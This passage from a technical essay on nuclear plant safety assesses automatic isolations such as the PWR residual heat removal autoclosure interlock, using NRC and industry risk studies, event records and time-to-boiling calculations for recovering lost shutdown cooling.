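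These tests need repeating in every plant state: at power, during cooldown, in cold shutdown, during refuelling and with one train out for maintenance. A zero pressure reading is normal in a depressurised plant but may indicate a broken pipe in a running one.

Mode changes need their own tests, because logic that works before and after a change may fail during it. The tester sends real demands while the software starts, restarts, tests itself or hands control to another channel. Tests also need to vary the timing of these demands. The Turkey Point defect appeared only 15 seconds or more into a simulation, so a test that sent a demand in the first few seconds would have missed it. Testing each of the four kinds of accident that FPL said the defect could affect, once early and once late in all 16 steps of the cycle, would have taken 128 tests. That number is practical on a simulator, and the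 tests would almost certainly have exposed the fault.

Finally, the assessor checks whether a diverse backup can restore the safety function when the shared software is wrong. For a valve that the software has closed, the backup could be a hard-wired switch downstream of the software that overrides its command. The operators also need a display with its own instruments, so that false data in the shared software doesn't mislead them. A second program from another team is weaker protection than it sounds, and Shorthill and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson as evidence that independently written programs don't necessarily fail independently.

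### The limits of testing

Testing can prove that software has no faults only if it covers every combination of inputs and stored states. That is possible for very simple devices, but a controller with 20 on-off inputs and 20 stored on-off values has about a trillion combinations, which would take 35 years to test at 1,000 per second.

A sample of tests gives a weaker result. If N tests, chosen at random to match the demands the plant will face, all succeed, the chance of failure per demand is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, and the tests must be repeated after any change to the program. The result also depends on how well the tests match real demands, and a good match is hard to ensure for accidents that have never happened.

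Turkey Point had a second software error that a sample of tests could easily miss. The containment spray pump might not start automatically if a high containment pressure signal arrived in a window of about 60 milliseconds, nearly 13 seconds after the emergency signal. FPL assumed that the pressure signal could arrive at any time in the first two minutes, so the chance of hitting the window was 0.06 ÷ 120, or one in 2,000. A thousand tests with random timing would have had a 61% chance of missing the error, and a 95% chance of finding it would have taken about 6,000 tests. FPL doubted that even sophisticated timing equipment could produce the failure repeatedly. The company's outside consultants found the error by studying the software's documentation.

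Tests also miss problems that their writers overlook. At Turkey Point, neither the logic designer nor the independent checker saw how the self-test interacted with the blocking signals, and nobody planned a test for it. The consultants criticised the verification plan for relying almost entirely on testing, and thought that more analysis of the requirements and design would probably have found the flaw. If a command can stop cooling, an assessor should therefore trace every logic path that can produce it, hold it on or block its reversal.

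## Deciding whether to keep an automatic isolation

Even an isolation that passes all these checks will sometimes act when it shouldn't, so someone has to decide whether the plant is safer with it than without it. The autoclosure interlock on the RHR suction valves is a good example because the regulator, a national laboratory and a reactor manufacturer all estimated its effect on safety in the 1980s, in enough detail that their figures can be checked against each other.

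### How the interlock's purpose became confused

Burns, Gerlowski and Malinchak (1987) trace the history of the auto-closure interlock in *Residual Heat Removal System Auto Closure Interlock Removal Report*, a study for the Diablo Canyon plant in California. A typical American PWR of the 1960s didn't have one. Its suction line had two closed valves, one kept from opening at high pressure by a different interlock and the other with its power disconnected by staff. The valve motors were also too weak to open a valve against a pressure difference of more than 600 psi. While the RHR system was running, a relief valve just beyond the suction valves protected the weaker piping.

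In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), NRC's predecessor, began asking for both valves to close automatically at high pressure. A meeting with reactor manufacturers in March 1974 produced two acceptable ways to protect the piping: automatic closure, or relief valves with enough capacity. The AEC still made automatic closure its official position. In 1975 NRC asked in written guidance for the valves to close whenever the reactor's pressure exceeded the RHR system's design pressure. A reader of that guidance would think the closure was meant to protect the piping from a pressure surge during cooling.

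Westinghouse, one of the manufacturers, argued for a higher closing pressure so that the valves wouldn't cut off the cooling too early. For a standard design that NRC reviewed in 1975, the closing pressure was 750 psi, high enough for the relief valves to act first. According to NRC's review, the interlock was meant to prevent a plant from running with only one barrier between the reactor and the weaker piping. But the 1981 edition of NRC's guidance still tied the closure to the design pressure. Diablo Canyon's safety analysis cited the interlocks as the reason for not analysing an overpressure accident in the RHR system.

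The interlock would be poor protection against a surge in any case, because the suction valves take about two minutes to close. The fastest surge that Burns and colleagues considered begins when operators start a reactor coolant pump while the steam generators are 50°F (28°C) hotter than the reactor's water. The water expands as the steam generators heat it. If no relief valve opens, the pressure rises by about 1,500 psi in roughly 90 seconds, so the surge reaches the weaker piping before the valves close.

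Closing the suction valves can also cause a pressure surge. A closed suction valve cuts the reactor off from the relief valve on the RHR line and blocks the letdown line, which carries water out of the reactor's piping while the charging pumps add more. If the pumps keep running, the pressure rises, and a cold reactor vessel is more brittle than a hot one. Other relief valves then have to limit the pressure.

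A single power failure could start this sequence. Each suction valve has its own pressure channel, powered by an instrument bus, a supply that several instruments share. Because the relays trip when they lose power, losing one bus closes one valve, which is enough to stop the flow. In April 1984, NRC staff concluded that this feature added almost nothing to the interlock's purpose and greatly increased the chance of losing all cooling. NRC's guidance also required that a power failure not change a suction valve's position. The valve's motor meets that requirement because it leaves the valve in place when it loses power, but the relays don't because they close the valve when they lose theirs.

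### The record of false closures

American PWRs had 25 recorded false closures in 206 reactor-years of operation through 1981. The NRC calculated a rate of 0.12 false closures a year at each plant, or about one every eight years. One valve closed in 22 of these events, and both closed in the other three.

Burns and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of 130 losses of shutdown cooling from 1976 to 1983, in which automatic closure is the largest single category:

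| Cause | Losses of cooling |
|---|---|
| Automatic closure of a suction valve | 37 |
| Too little water in the reactor's piping to supply the pumps | 26 |
| A pump stopped or failed | 21 |
| Water escaped through the cooling system | 10 |
| A suction valve wouldn't open | 8 |
| Other causes | 28 |

Human error caused most of the automatic closures. Better transmitters would therefore have prevented few of them.

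There were probably more false closures than the event reports show. Chu and colleagues found one false closure at the Zion plant in the national database of event reports, but an industry study recorded 16 there between 1975 and 1982. That is about one a year for each of Zion's two reactors, eight times NRC's average. Crews often reverse false closures within minutes and may not report them, so an assessor who relies on reports to a regulator may miss most of them.

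### NRC's estimate of the risk

NRC estimated the risk by multiplying the rate of false closures in the record by the chances that each way of cooling the core would then fail. It did this for the existing design and for a changed design that had better alarms and procedures and required both pressure channels to agree before a valve would close.

| Factor | Existing design | Changed design |
|---|---|---|
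| False closures a year | 0.12 | 0.018 |
| Chance that the crew fails to restore RHR cooling | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Chance that the steam generators have no feedwater | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the charging pumps are unavailable | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Core melts a year | 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ |

The calculation for the changed design on NRC's web page shows 1 instead of 0.1 for feedwater, but only 0.1 gives the stated result. The changes would therefore prevent about 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ core melts a year at each plant, or about one every 230,000 years.

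The 0.04 comes from one of the 25 false closures, at Davis-Besse, where operators needed two and a half hours to refill the system and vent the air from it. In the other 24, operators reopened the valve at once. The delay at Davis-Besse damaged nothing, so the NRC thought 0.04 was much too pessimistic.

The figures for feedwater and the charging pumps may be too optimistic. NRC chose them by judgement and noted that no rule required either system to be available in cold shutdown, when crews often take equipment out for maintenance. Chu and colleagues assumed that the steam generators can't cool the reactor once staff have drained its piping. In that state the 0.1 becomes 1, and the estimate for the existing design rises to 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ a year.

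Even so, the changes looked cheap. NRC estimated that they would cost $47,200 per plant and avert 20,000 man-rem of radiation dose to the public over the remaining lives of 58 plants. A man-rem is one rem to one person. Including NRC's own costs, that comes to about $137 per man-rem, and the issue received a high priority.

NRC assumed that the changed logic would be just as reliable when the pressure really was high, so its calculation left out the possibility that a fault in either channel could now keep the valves open. The Diablo Canyon study contains the figures needed to judge how much this matters.

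### Replacing the interlock with an alarm at Diablo Canyon

Pacific Gas and Electric, the plant's owner, commissioned the study, and Burns and colleagues carried it out at Westinghouse. Both companies had a stake in the result, because the owner wanted to justify removing the interlock and Westinghouse had maintained since the mid-1970s that relief valves were sufficient.

The proposal was to disconnect the signal that closed the valves and keep the interlock that prevented them from opening at high pressure. A new alarm would sound if the pressure was high and either valve wasn't fully closed. The alarm would read the valve's position from a switch on the valve stem, which would keep working when staff cut power to the valve's motor. A new procedure would tell operators to close the open valve or, if they couldn't, return the plant to shutdown.

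The study's text and a note on the wiring diagram differ on how the existing interlock works. According to the text, one of the two valves closed automatically only if the reactor's pressure and a temperature were both high. According to the note, the contact closes if either is high. If the note is correct, a false temperature reading alone could close the valve.

The study's main results were these:

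| Measure | With the interlock | With the alarm instead |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-of-coolant accidents through the RHR line at power, per year | 6.17 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.76 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The same accidents during shutdown, per year | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 4.3 × 10⁻¹² |
| RHR unavailability, 72 hours of cooling | 2.08% | 2.07% |
| RHR unavailability, six weeks of cooling | 2.28% | 2.21% |

At power, reactor water can reach the weaker piping only if it gets past both valves. In the study's model, this happens if both valves rupture, or if one is open and the other ruptures. When exposed to full pressure, each valve ruptures at a rate of 10⁻⁷ an hour, or 8.76 × 10⁻⁴ a year. Over the 18 months between refuellings, the average chance that the second valve has also ruptured is 6.57 × 10⁻⁴. Multiplying this by the yearly rupture rate gives a frequency of 5.76 × 10⁻⁷ a year for both valves rupturing. The interlock doesn't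 affect this figure, because it can't repair a ruptured valve.

All of the improvement therefore comes from the cases where one valve is open. Their frequency falls from 4.2 × 10⁻⁸ a year to about 10⁻¹¹ because of the alarm, and removing the interlock contributes nothing. In the most common case, a valve sticks open when the operator tries to close it, and no one notices the status light. The interlock can't close a stuck valve, but an alarm would reveal it. A plant that added the alarm and kept the interlock would have done at least as well on this measure. Burns and colleagues compared the existing design only with two designs that had an alarm and no interlock, so their comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

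Their figures also show how much the interlock achieves in its intended job. They put the chance that operators leave a given valve open at 5.25 × 10⁻⁴, and the chance that they then miss the status light at 5 × 10⁻³. Together these give 2.6 × 10⁻⁶. If the plant had neither an interlock nor an alarm, the accident would still require the other valve to rupture, so forgotten valves would cause about

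2 × 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ × 8.76 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 4.6 × 10⁻⁹

accidents a year. The interlock can prevent no more than that at power. This is a small benefit beside the 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ core melts a year that NRC attributed to false closures, a figure about a thousand times larger.

The same figures give an upper limit for the effect that NRC left out. With the interlock in place, an open valve contributes 4.2 × 10⁻⁸ accidents a year. Even if the two-channel logic doubled that contribution, the increase would be about 1% of the core melts that NRC expected the changes to prevent.

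### Does removal make shutdown accidents more likely?

In the study's model, removing the interlock makes a loss of coolant during shutdown about 350 times more likely. The accident starts with a pressure surge, for instance because something blocks the letdown line, which happens 0.101 times a year. The RHR relief valve then fails to open (3 × 10⁻⁴), as do both sets of relief equipment that protect the cold reactor vessel (1.5 × 10⁻⁵). The operators have ten minutes to isolate the RHR system after the alarm sounds, and they fail to do so with a chance of 5 × 10⁻³. The product is

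0.101 × 3 × 10⁻⁴ × 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ × 5 × 10⁻³ ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻¹² a year.

With the interlock, the chance of failing to isolate is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 5 × 10⁻³, which accounts for the factor of 350. An unwanted start of an emergency or charging pump adds about as much again.

Nobody can know a frequency as low as 10⁻¹², since the calculation assumes that nothing could disable the relief valve and the other relief equipment together. If a shared cause, such as a calibration mistake, disabled all of them once in a million surges, the two kinds of surge would cause about 10⁻⁹ accidents a year without the interlock. That is over 200 times the study's estimate but still less than 0.2% of the figure at power, so the increase would not affect the decision.

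### The missing false closures

The improvement in cooling looks tiny. Over six weeks, or 1,008 hours, removing the interlock reduces RHR unavailability by 0.07 percentage points. Most of the 2.28% comes from failures to start the system, chiefly a suction valve that won't open, which removal doesn't affect. But the estimate for false closures is also far too low, as a comparison with operating experience shows:

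| Basis | False closures expected in 1,008 hours |
|---|---|
| The study's model of the valves and their controls | 0.0009 |
| NRC's 0.12 a year | 0.034 |
| Chu and colleagues' count of 64 closures | 0.036 |
| The study's own record of RHR isolations, 0.234 a year | 0.066 |

The two yearly rates have to be divided by the hours a plant spends in shutdown, which Chu and colleagues estimated at 3,550 a year. The last row may include isolations from other causes. Even so, the rate estimated from experience is about 40 to 70 times the model's. The study used the 0.234 figure in its analysis of pressure surges, so it contains two incompatible rates for much the same event.

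The study's data on electrical parts suggest a reason. Burns and colleagues say that losing one power bus closes the suction valves, and they give a bus a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ an hour. Over 1,008 hours that comes to 0.001, which is more than their total for all causes. So the total can't include bus failures at that rate, let alone the technician mistakes they name as the main cause of past closures.

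A similar error had occurred in an industry study of Zion. The study started with an assumed closure rate of 2.33 × 10⁻⁸ an hour, then adjusted it to account for three closures in 27,888 hours. The assumed rate came mainly from mechanical valve failures and left out false control signals. It lowered the result to 1.38 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, about an eighth of the 1.08 × 10⁻⁴ calculated from the three closures alone. Chu and colleagues redid the calculation with a starting rate based on closures at all PWRs and got 9.34 × 10⁻⁵ an hour.

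Correcting the Diablo Canyon figure strengthens the case for removing the interlock. In the study's model, removal prevents two-thirds of false closures. If a plant can expect 0.036 false closures in six weeks, removal lowers the chance of losing RHR cooling by about 2.4 percentage points, over 30 times the improvement that the study reported. Although interested parties conducted the study, this error makes the benefit look smaller. Their comparison of the interlock with an alarm exaggerates the benefit, because it credits removal with an improvement that the alarm produced.

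### What removal was worth

Losing cooling is only the start of an accident, so a large reduction in false closures may bring a much smaller reduction in core damage. Chu and colleagues estimated that a typical PWR lost its shutdown cooling about once in three years, and that these losses led to core damage at a rate of 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ a year. They then compared three improvements:

| Improvement | Fewer losses of cooling | Less core damage from those losses |
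|---|---|---|
| Remove the autoclosure interlock | 60% | 8% |
| Better gauges for the reactor's water level | 22% | 78% |
| Better instruments for the RHR pumps, with emergency procedures | 0% | 90% |

The interlock caused most of the losses of cooling but little of the damage, because crews usually reopened the valve within about 15 minutes, long before the core would have been in danger. Draining too much water caused fewer losses, but they happened when the reactor's piping was already partly empty, and recovery took longer. The 90% in the last row is an upper limit because Chu and colleagues assumed that operators with the new instruments would always recognise a loss of cooling and start the right response.

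An 8% reduction still means about 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ fewer core-damage accidents a year. That is about 700 times the number of leaks that the interlock could prevent at power, according to the Diablo Canyon figures. Even if operators were a hundred times more likely to leave a valve open unnoticed than Burns and colleagues assumed, removing the interlock would prevent about seven times as many accidents as it allowed.

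The best argument for keeping the interlock is that a leak through the RHR line could be worse than a core melt after a false closure, because it can release radioactive material outside the containment. But NRC assumed that half of the core-melt accidents after a false closure would cause a severe release, with a public dose of 5.4 million man-rem. A leak would have to be hundreds of times worse than that to outweigh the risk from false closures. NRC's calculation put about 2.7 million people within 50 miles, so each of them would have to receive several hundred rem.

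Burns and colleagues quote a similar finding for a different plant. Sandia National Laboratories analyzed Calvert Cliffs and found that the risk of a core melt was lowest in a design with no autoclosure interlocks. With the interlocks, loss of suction contributed more to that risk than leaks through the RHR line did, whatever value the analysts assumed for the crew's chance of recovery.

In 1977 Westinghouse recommended a less drastic option, which was for operators to cut the power to the suction valves when a closure was most likely to damage the pumps, such as during refuelling, so that a false signal couldn't close the valves. The interlock would still work during startup if staff had restored the power by then, but they might forget. Cutting the power also stops the valves from closing when operators need them to, for example to stop a leak in the RHR system.

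NRC's view changed over these years. In January 1985 its staff saw no reason yet to allow removal of the automatic isolation at every plant, and asked each applicant to show a net improvement in safety. The application had to cover relief valve capacity, alarms, the interlock against opening, and some other way to ensure that both valves were closed. By July 1987 NRC had approved removal at Kewaunee, in Wisconsin.

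NRC had meanwhile widened Issue 99 to cover losses of cooling in a partly drained reactor, and a serious loss of cooling at Diablo Canyon 2 in April 1987 added to the concern. NRC closed the issue in 1988 by asking plants, in Generic Letter 88-17, for better instruments, procedures and controls. It expected these changes to cut the risk of core damage by a factor of ten. It recommended removing the interlock but didn't require it, because removal would reduce the risk only slightly further. NRC's account of the issue doesn't include the number of plants that followed the recommendation.

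That was a reasonable decision on the figures available. If the other changes did cut the risk tenfold, and removing the interlock then cut the remaining risk by 8%, removal would reduce the risk by about 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ a year. This is small, but it's over 70 times the protection the interlock gives at power. The owner of a plant with adequate relief valves would have had good reason to remove the interlock, and the low cost of an alarm and a disconnected wire would have made the choice easier.

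### An isolation that stops a reactor draining

The result can be different for an isolation that is often needed. NRC's *Issue 129* deals with boiling-water reactors that drain through misaligned valves during shutdown cooling. The fastest route, a 20-inch pipe to the pool in the containment, opens if two particular valves are open together. About half of the 30 or so plants had an interlock to prevent this. All the plants had an automatic system that closed the shutdown cooling valves when the flow was too high or the water too low, but not all were formally required to keep it on during shutdown cooling.

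The proposal was to fit the interlock everywhere and require every plant to keep the automatic isolation active. NRC found 11 drainings in about 100 reactor-years, or one in nine. For each kind of draining it multiplied the frequency by the chances that the isolation, the operators and the emergency water supply would all fail. For a fast draining before refuelling begins, the existing design gave

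0.041 × 0.03 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ core melts a year.

The total for all kinds of draining was 4.4 × 10⁻⁸, and the proposal would have eliminated nearly all of it. The work would have cost $1.33 million and averted 2.7 man-rem of public dose, or about $500,000 per man-rem. Workers would have received an estimated 57 man-rem while installing and testing the interlocks. The real benefit was probably even smaller, because the vessel's design stops draining when about a third of the core is uncovered, and boiling water can keep the exposed fuel cool for over an hour. The NRC dropped the issue.

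This decision gives little reason to remove the automatic isolation that plants already had. NRC assumed that this isolation would fail in only 3% of drainings. Without it, the same calculation gives about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ core melts a year, so the isolation prevents about 300 times as many accidents as the autoclosure interlock does at power. Drainings are fairly common, whereas a PWR rarely returns to full pressure with a suction valve open.

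But NRC's calculation omits false isolations, which would also stop the cooling in boiling-water reactors. Suppose they happened 0.12 times a year, as in PWRs. The isolation would then do more harm than good if more than about one in 80,000 of them led to a core melt. NRC's figures for PWRs imply a higher rate, one in 25,000. That rate may not apply to boiling-water reactors, which have other ways of cooling the core. Even so, an assessor would need their record of false isolations before deciding to keep the system.

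The proposed interlock prevents operators from opening a dangerous combination of valves. Its advantage over the automatic isolation is that it doesn't close a valve already carrying cooling water. A fault in the interlock might delay the start of cooling, but operators are at the controls then and will notice. The PWR interlock against opening works in the same way, and Burns and colleagues kept it in every design they considered.

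### Questions to ask of any automatic isolation

An assessor who has to decide whether to keep, change or remove an isolation can work through these questions:

- What condition is the isolation meant to detect? Designers, operators and safety documents should all give the same answer.
- What else protects the plant from that condition, and does it still work after the isolation has acted?
- Can the isolation finish in time, given the fastest event it has to stop?
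- How often has the condition occurred, and how often has the isolation acted without it? Plant logs are a better source than reports to a regulator.
- In which plant states is the isolation needed? If staff can safely switch it off in the others, what makes sure that they switch it on again?
- Would an alarm be enough, or an interlock that only prevents a valve from opening?
- Does each proposed design differ from the existing one in a single respect? If it differs in two, which one produces the benefit?
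- Does the calculation include false isolations as well as missed ones, and does its rate for them match the record?
- If the isolation acts wrongly, how long do people have to restore the safety function, and what can they use until then?

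## Detecting and reversing a wrong shutdown in time

A crew can safely reverse a wrong isolation only if they finish before the loss of the function causes harm. Their margin is the time to harm, minus the time they need to notice the loss, find the cause, decide what to do and do it. In a reactor that has lost cooling, the time to harm depends mainly on how much water the reactor holds and how much residual heat the core gives off.

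### How long the water takes to boil

If all the residual heat goes into the water, the time to boiling is

t = mc(T_boil − T) ÷ P.

Here m is the mass of water, c is the heat that warms one kilogram by 1°C (4,190 joules), T is the starting temperature and P is the residual heat. For 100,000 kilograms of water at 50°C and 17 megawatts of residual heat, this gives

100,000 × 4,190 × 50 ÷ 17,000,000 ≈ 1,230 seconds,

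or about 21 minutes. In the 3,293-megawatt reference plant, 17 megawatts is about half a percent of full power. Burns and colleagues warned that water could boil as little as twenty minutes after a loss of cooling. They meant the period just after the RHR system starts, when the core gives off more heat and the water is hotter, so the match confirms only the rough size of the answer.

More water, cooler water or a later date lengthens the time:

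| Water | Starting temperature | Residual heat | Time to boiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tonnes | 80°C | 17 MW | 8 minutes |
| 100 tonnes | 50°C | 17 MW | 21 minutes |
| 300 tonnes | 50°C | 17 MW | 1 hour |
| 300 tonnes | 50°C | 8.5 MW | 2 hours |
| 1,500 tonnes, with the cavity above the reactor flooded | 50°C | 8.5 MW | 10 hours |

The formula assumes that the water mixes evenly. Once the pumps stop, the water around the core heats faster than the rest, so boiling can start sooner. The vessel's metal absorbs some heat, which delays boiling.

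Boiling is a sensible deadline for restoring cooling because it makes recovery harder. It doesn't damage the fuel while water still covers it, and if 40 of the 100 tonnes lie above the fuel, boiling them away takes another hour and a half. At Waterford 3, a PWR in Louisiana, operators draining the reactor on 14 July 1986 left a drain path open too long, and the cooling pump lost suction. According to NRC's *Shutdown and Low-Power Operation at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants* (1993), the water boiled about 45 minutes later and steam filled both suction lines. The written method for clearing the lines used a vacuum, which doesn't work on water above its normal boiling point. The crew took three hours to restore cooling by repeatedly starting a pump and drawing water through small warm-up lines, which no procedure described.

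### Where the time goes

A false trigger cut off cooling at River Bend, a boiling-water reactor in Louisiana, on 10 January 2016, a day after the reactor shut down. *Special Nuclear Inspection* (Lochbaum, 2016), an article for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, recounts an NRC inspection team's findings. An interlock closes two valves in the cooling line if reactor pressure exceeds 135 psi. Procedures required workers to bypass the interlock once the water was at 200°F (93°C) or below, because a single pump might then be the only means of cooling. Other interlocks would still close the valves above 200 psi.

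Workers bypass the interlock by connecting a wire, called a jumper, across its relay. That night the jumper's bare metal tip touched a nearby part of the panel and caused a short circuit, which closed both valves. The pump then stopped automatically, which kept it from overheating.

| Time | Event | Water temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 2:47 a.m. | Valves close and the pump stops | 128°F (53°C) |
| 2:50 | Control room sends a worker to open a valve by hand | |
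| 3:51 | Worker opens the valve | |
| 4:01 | Operators restart the pump | 196.7°F (91.5°C) |

The crew noticed the loss and chose a response within three minutes, then needed another 71 to carry it out. The valve was in an area with raised radiation, and the worker had to complete paperwork before going in. The pump restarted about 16 minutes before the water would have boiled at the measured heating rate. A better alarm could have saved three minutes at most, whereas an entry permit prepared in advance might have saved most of an hour.

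Other plants have had more time. NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual, Chapter 4.10, Shutdown Plant Problems* lists several losses of cooling, three of which appear here with River Bend:

| Plant | Time since shutdown | Without cooling | Temperature rise per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| River Bend | 1 day | 74 minutes | 56°F (31°C) |
| Columbia | Day 3 of the outage | 46 minutes | 44°F (25°C) |
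| Peach Bottom 3 | 10 days | 2½ hours | 5°F (3°C) |
| Perry | Late in the outage | About 1 hour | 3°F (2°C) |

Differences in the amount of water explain part of the spread. At Peach Bottom, the estimated time to boiling was 31 hours, but at the measured rate the water would have boiled in about 22 hours. A crew should therefore check any estimate against the thermometer.

A designer can also work out how fast recovery has to be. To estimate the chance that a repair comes too late, NRC's analysts used an exponential model with the observed repair time as its median. If h is the median recovery time, the chance that cooling is still off after time t is

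2^(−t/h).

The 2oo3 design discussed earlier met its harm limit only if fewer than about one false trip in 220 did harm. To meet that limit, the time to boiling, t, must be about 7.8 times the median recovery time, h. If the water boils in two hours, the median recovery can take about 16 minutes, close to the 15 minutes in which crews usually reopened a suction valve. If it boils in 21 minutes, the median must be under three minutes.

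The model overstates the chance of meeting short deadlines because it treats a repair as equally likely in the first minute and in any other. For improvised actions outside the control room, NRC's analysts added 20 minutes to the response times, which would use up almost all of a 21-minute limit. They also called their estimates for recoveries over 6 to 24 hours very uncertain.

### Diablo Canyon and the need for better instruments

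Diablo Canyon 2 lost its cooling on 10 April 1987 because of air in the pumps, not a false trigger. Operators had lowered the water to the level of the large pipes that join the reactor vessel, a condition called midloop. More water escaped through a leaking valve, and air entered both residual heat removal (RHR) pumps. The water boiled for an extended period. NRC analysts later estimated that, given these failures, the chance of core damage was about one in 20,000.

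A loss like this is easy to miss because the usual thermometers are in the RHR system's own piping. When the flow stops, they no longer measure the water in the core, so the reading can stay steady while the core heats up. NRC found that operators had no temperature indication in numerous PWR heatups. The agency also notes that, in Chu and colleagues' study, failure to diagnose and restore lost cooling in a partly drained reactor accounted for 64% of the core-damage risk in shutdown.

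NRC issued Generic Letter 88-17 on 17 October 1988, after three more events that year. Its main requests address different parts of the time budget:

| Purpose | What the letter asked of PWR owners |
|---|---|
| Notice the loss | Two independent, continuous readings of water level and of temperature at the core outlet; visible and audible alarms in the control room; indications of how well the cooling system is working |
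| Diagnose it and decide | Training on the Diablo Canyon event shortly before draining; procedures backed by analysis |
| Restore cooling | At least two ways to add water besides the normal cooling pumps; equipment for staff to communicate |
| Lengthen the time available | Avoid work that could disturb the reactor's water while the level is low |
| Limit the harm if recovery fails | Procedures to close the containment before the core could be uncovered |

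The temperature readings were for midloop operation with the vessel head in place. Plants were asked to meet some requests before they next drained their reactors, and others, such as the alarms, as soon as practical.

NRC teams visited 11 sites in 1991 and used inspection data from six more. Water-level instruments in PWRs had improved greatly, but many operators still didn't know that a temperature reading could be wrong when there was no flow. Some plants went for long periods without a valid temperature reading, or had no suitable alarm. Others monitored the RHR pumps with pressure gauges whose range was too wide to show pump problems.

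### Alarms and displays

An alarm on valve position detects only one cause of lost cooling. At Peach Bottom a pump tripped, and nothing at the pump or its breaker showed why. A low-flow alarm would respond to a tripped pump, a closed valve or a pump full of air. Burns and colleagues describe one in the Diablo Canyon design. They also proposed replacing the autoclosure interlock with an alarm, but that alarm warns only when a suction valve is open, so it can't detect one that has closed wrongly.

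The flow sensor should be on the line into the reactor. RHR pumps have a bypass line that returns water from the outlet to the inlet, so a pump can keep running while no water reaches the core. A thermometer just above the core provides a separate check.

The alarm also has to stand out. Control rooms typically have many alarm lights on during shutdown because the alarms were designed for a running plant. Of the sites the NRC teams visited, only Arkansas Nuclear One had a panel for the main shutdown measurements, and it wasn't yet in service. Some operators elsewhere said even grouping the existing lights would help, though others were confident they would recognise an unusual pattern.

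Once the crew know that cooling has stopped, they need to know which trigger fired. At Davis-Besse, no alarm showed this. The display should keep the first signal on screen after it clears, with the reading that caused it and an independent reading beside it. A crew who see 2,000 psi on one transmitter and 200 psi on another can suspect a false trigger at once. At Braidwood 1 in December 1989, operators quickly concluded that an open relief valve was draining the reactor, but took two and a half hours to find it because it was on the train that wasn't running. Cooling continued, so they had time to search.

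### Resetting and reopening

A false signal that closes a valve can also keep it closed. At Diablo Canyon, the transmitter that closed each suction valve above about 700 psi also prevented operators from opening it above about 390 psi. If the transmitter stuck at a high reading, it would close the valve and then block the command to reopen it. A designer can avoid this by using a different transmitter to control reopening, or by giving operators an override for use when other instruments show normal pressure.

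A wrong closure can also cause a real rise in pressure if the charging pumps keep running. Above 390 psi the interlock correctly keeps the valve closed, and at higher pressures the motor is too weak to open it. The recovery procedure should therefore begin by stopping the charging pumps or relieving the pressure. Staff should also test the valve against the largest pressure difference it could face in this sequence, a test nobody had run on the Davis-Besse feedwater valves.

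Without power, someone has to open the valve by hand, and reaching it can be as hard as it was at Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1. The suction valves at Diablo Canyon are inside the containment, and once the water boils, steam could make it too hot to enter. Plants should therefore have permits, keys and tools ready and time the job in a drill. Arkansas Nuclear One did this for its containment hatch, which staff had to be able to close within about 15 minutes of losing RHR cooling. The plant kept the tools in a labelled box beside the hatch and held unannounced exercises.

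### A second way to cool the core

If the valve won't open, the crew need a way to cool the core that doesn't use the same line. When an electrical fault closed the suction line at Susquehanna 1 on 3 February 1990, operators cooled the reactor through the large pool of water in its containment. By 1993 Braidwood's procedure listed seven alternatives to the normal system, with tables showing which would work in each plant state. Crystal River 3's procedures had gone from listing two sources of make-up water in 1986 to listing five.

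Each alternative cooling method has to work in the conditions created by the loss of normal cooling, so a long list of alternatives isn't enough. Draining water into the reactor by gravity needs no pump, but at Waterford the pipes rose higher than the top of the storage tank, so the water couldn't flow. Steam generators can remove heat only if staff have kept them ready. The NRC found that methods without pumps could delay or prevent a severe accident in a pressurized water reactor, but that plants had no procedures or training for them.

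Plants also protect the equipment they are relying on by roping it off and naming it in the daily plan, but this doesn't always work. At Perry, the protected cooling pump tripped when a technician tried to fit a jumper in a protected panel for a test. At Brunswick 2, technicians operated a suction valve in a protected train without the operators' approval, and the plant lost cooling for about 15 minutes. Locking the panels would protect the equipment better than signs do, as long as the operators hold a key.

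### Overrides and bypasses

A bypass prevents a trigger from acting, and an override lets an operator move equipment despite a trigger that is already active. Both can prevent or shorten a wrong shutdown, but can also leave the plant unprotected when the condition behind the trigger is real.

Frequent false trips tempt staff to bypass safety functions. If 14 of every 15 closures are false, as in the leak-detector example, staff who disable the detector will usually seem to have been right. The danger grows the longer a bypass lasts. The 2oo3 design with a 5% common-cause share had an average chance of 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ of missing a demand. Disabling it for two and a half hours a year while the plant needs it doubles that chance. If someone forgets to restore it for a month, the chance rises to about 8%, nearly 300 times the original.

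The study of Grand Gulf shows how a deliberate bypass can change a plant's risks. During shutdown, staff disable the automatic supply of extra water to the containment pool for safety reasons. If the reactor then loses coolant, an operator must act to keep the emergency pumps running. Loss-of-coolant accidents were the largest class of risk in the shutdown analysis but didn't feature in the full-power analysis. The NRC considers this bypass the most likely reason for the difference.

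Fitting a bypass can also cause the shutdown it is meant to prevent. River Bend had already lost cooling this way on 23 June 1994, when workers dropped one end of a jumper into the same panel. They restored cooling in 18 minutes. The plant then required workers to switch off the circuit while they fitted the jumper. Five years later it let them leave the circuit on if they used a jumper with rubber-covered tips. In 2016 the workers used an old jumper with bare tips. Lochbaum reports that the NRC team cited both this mistake and the plant's inadequate procedures for responding to the loss of cooling, and gave each finding the NRC's lowest rating.

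Three rules limit the danger of a bypass:

- **Time limit.** The bypass ends after a set number of hours, or as soon as the plant enters a state that needs the protection. Extending it takes a new decision.
- **Visible status.** A light or message in the control room shows every active bypass, and each shift passes the list to the next.
- **Authorisation.** Someone other than the person doing the work approves the bypass, after checking what else protects the plant. If nothing does, a named person watches the reading and can act by hand.

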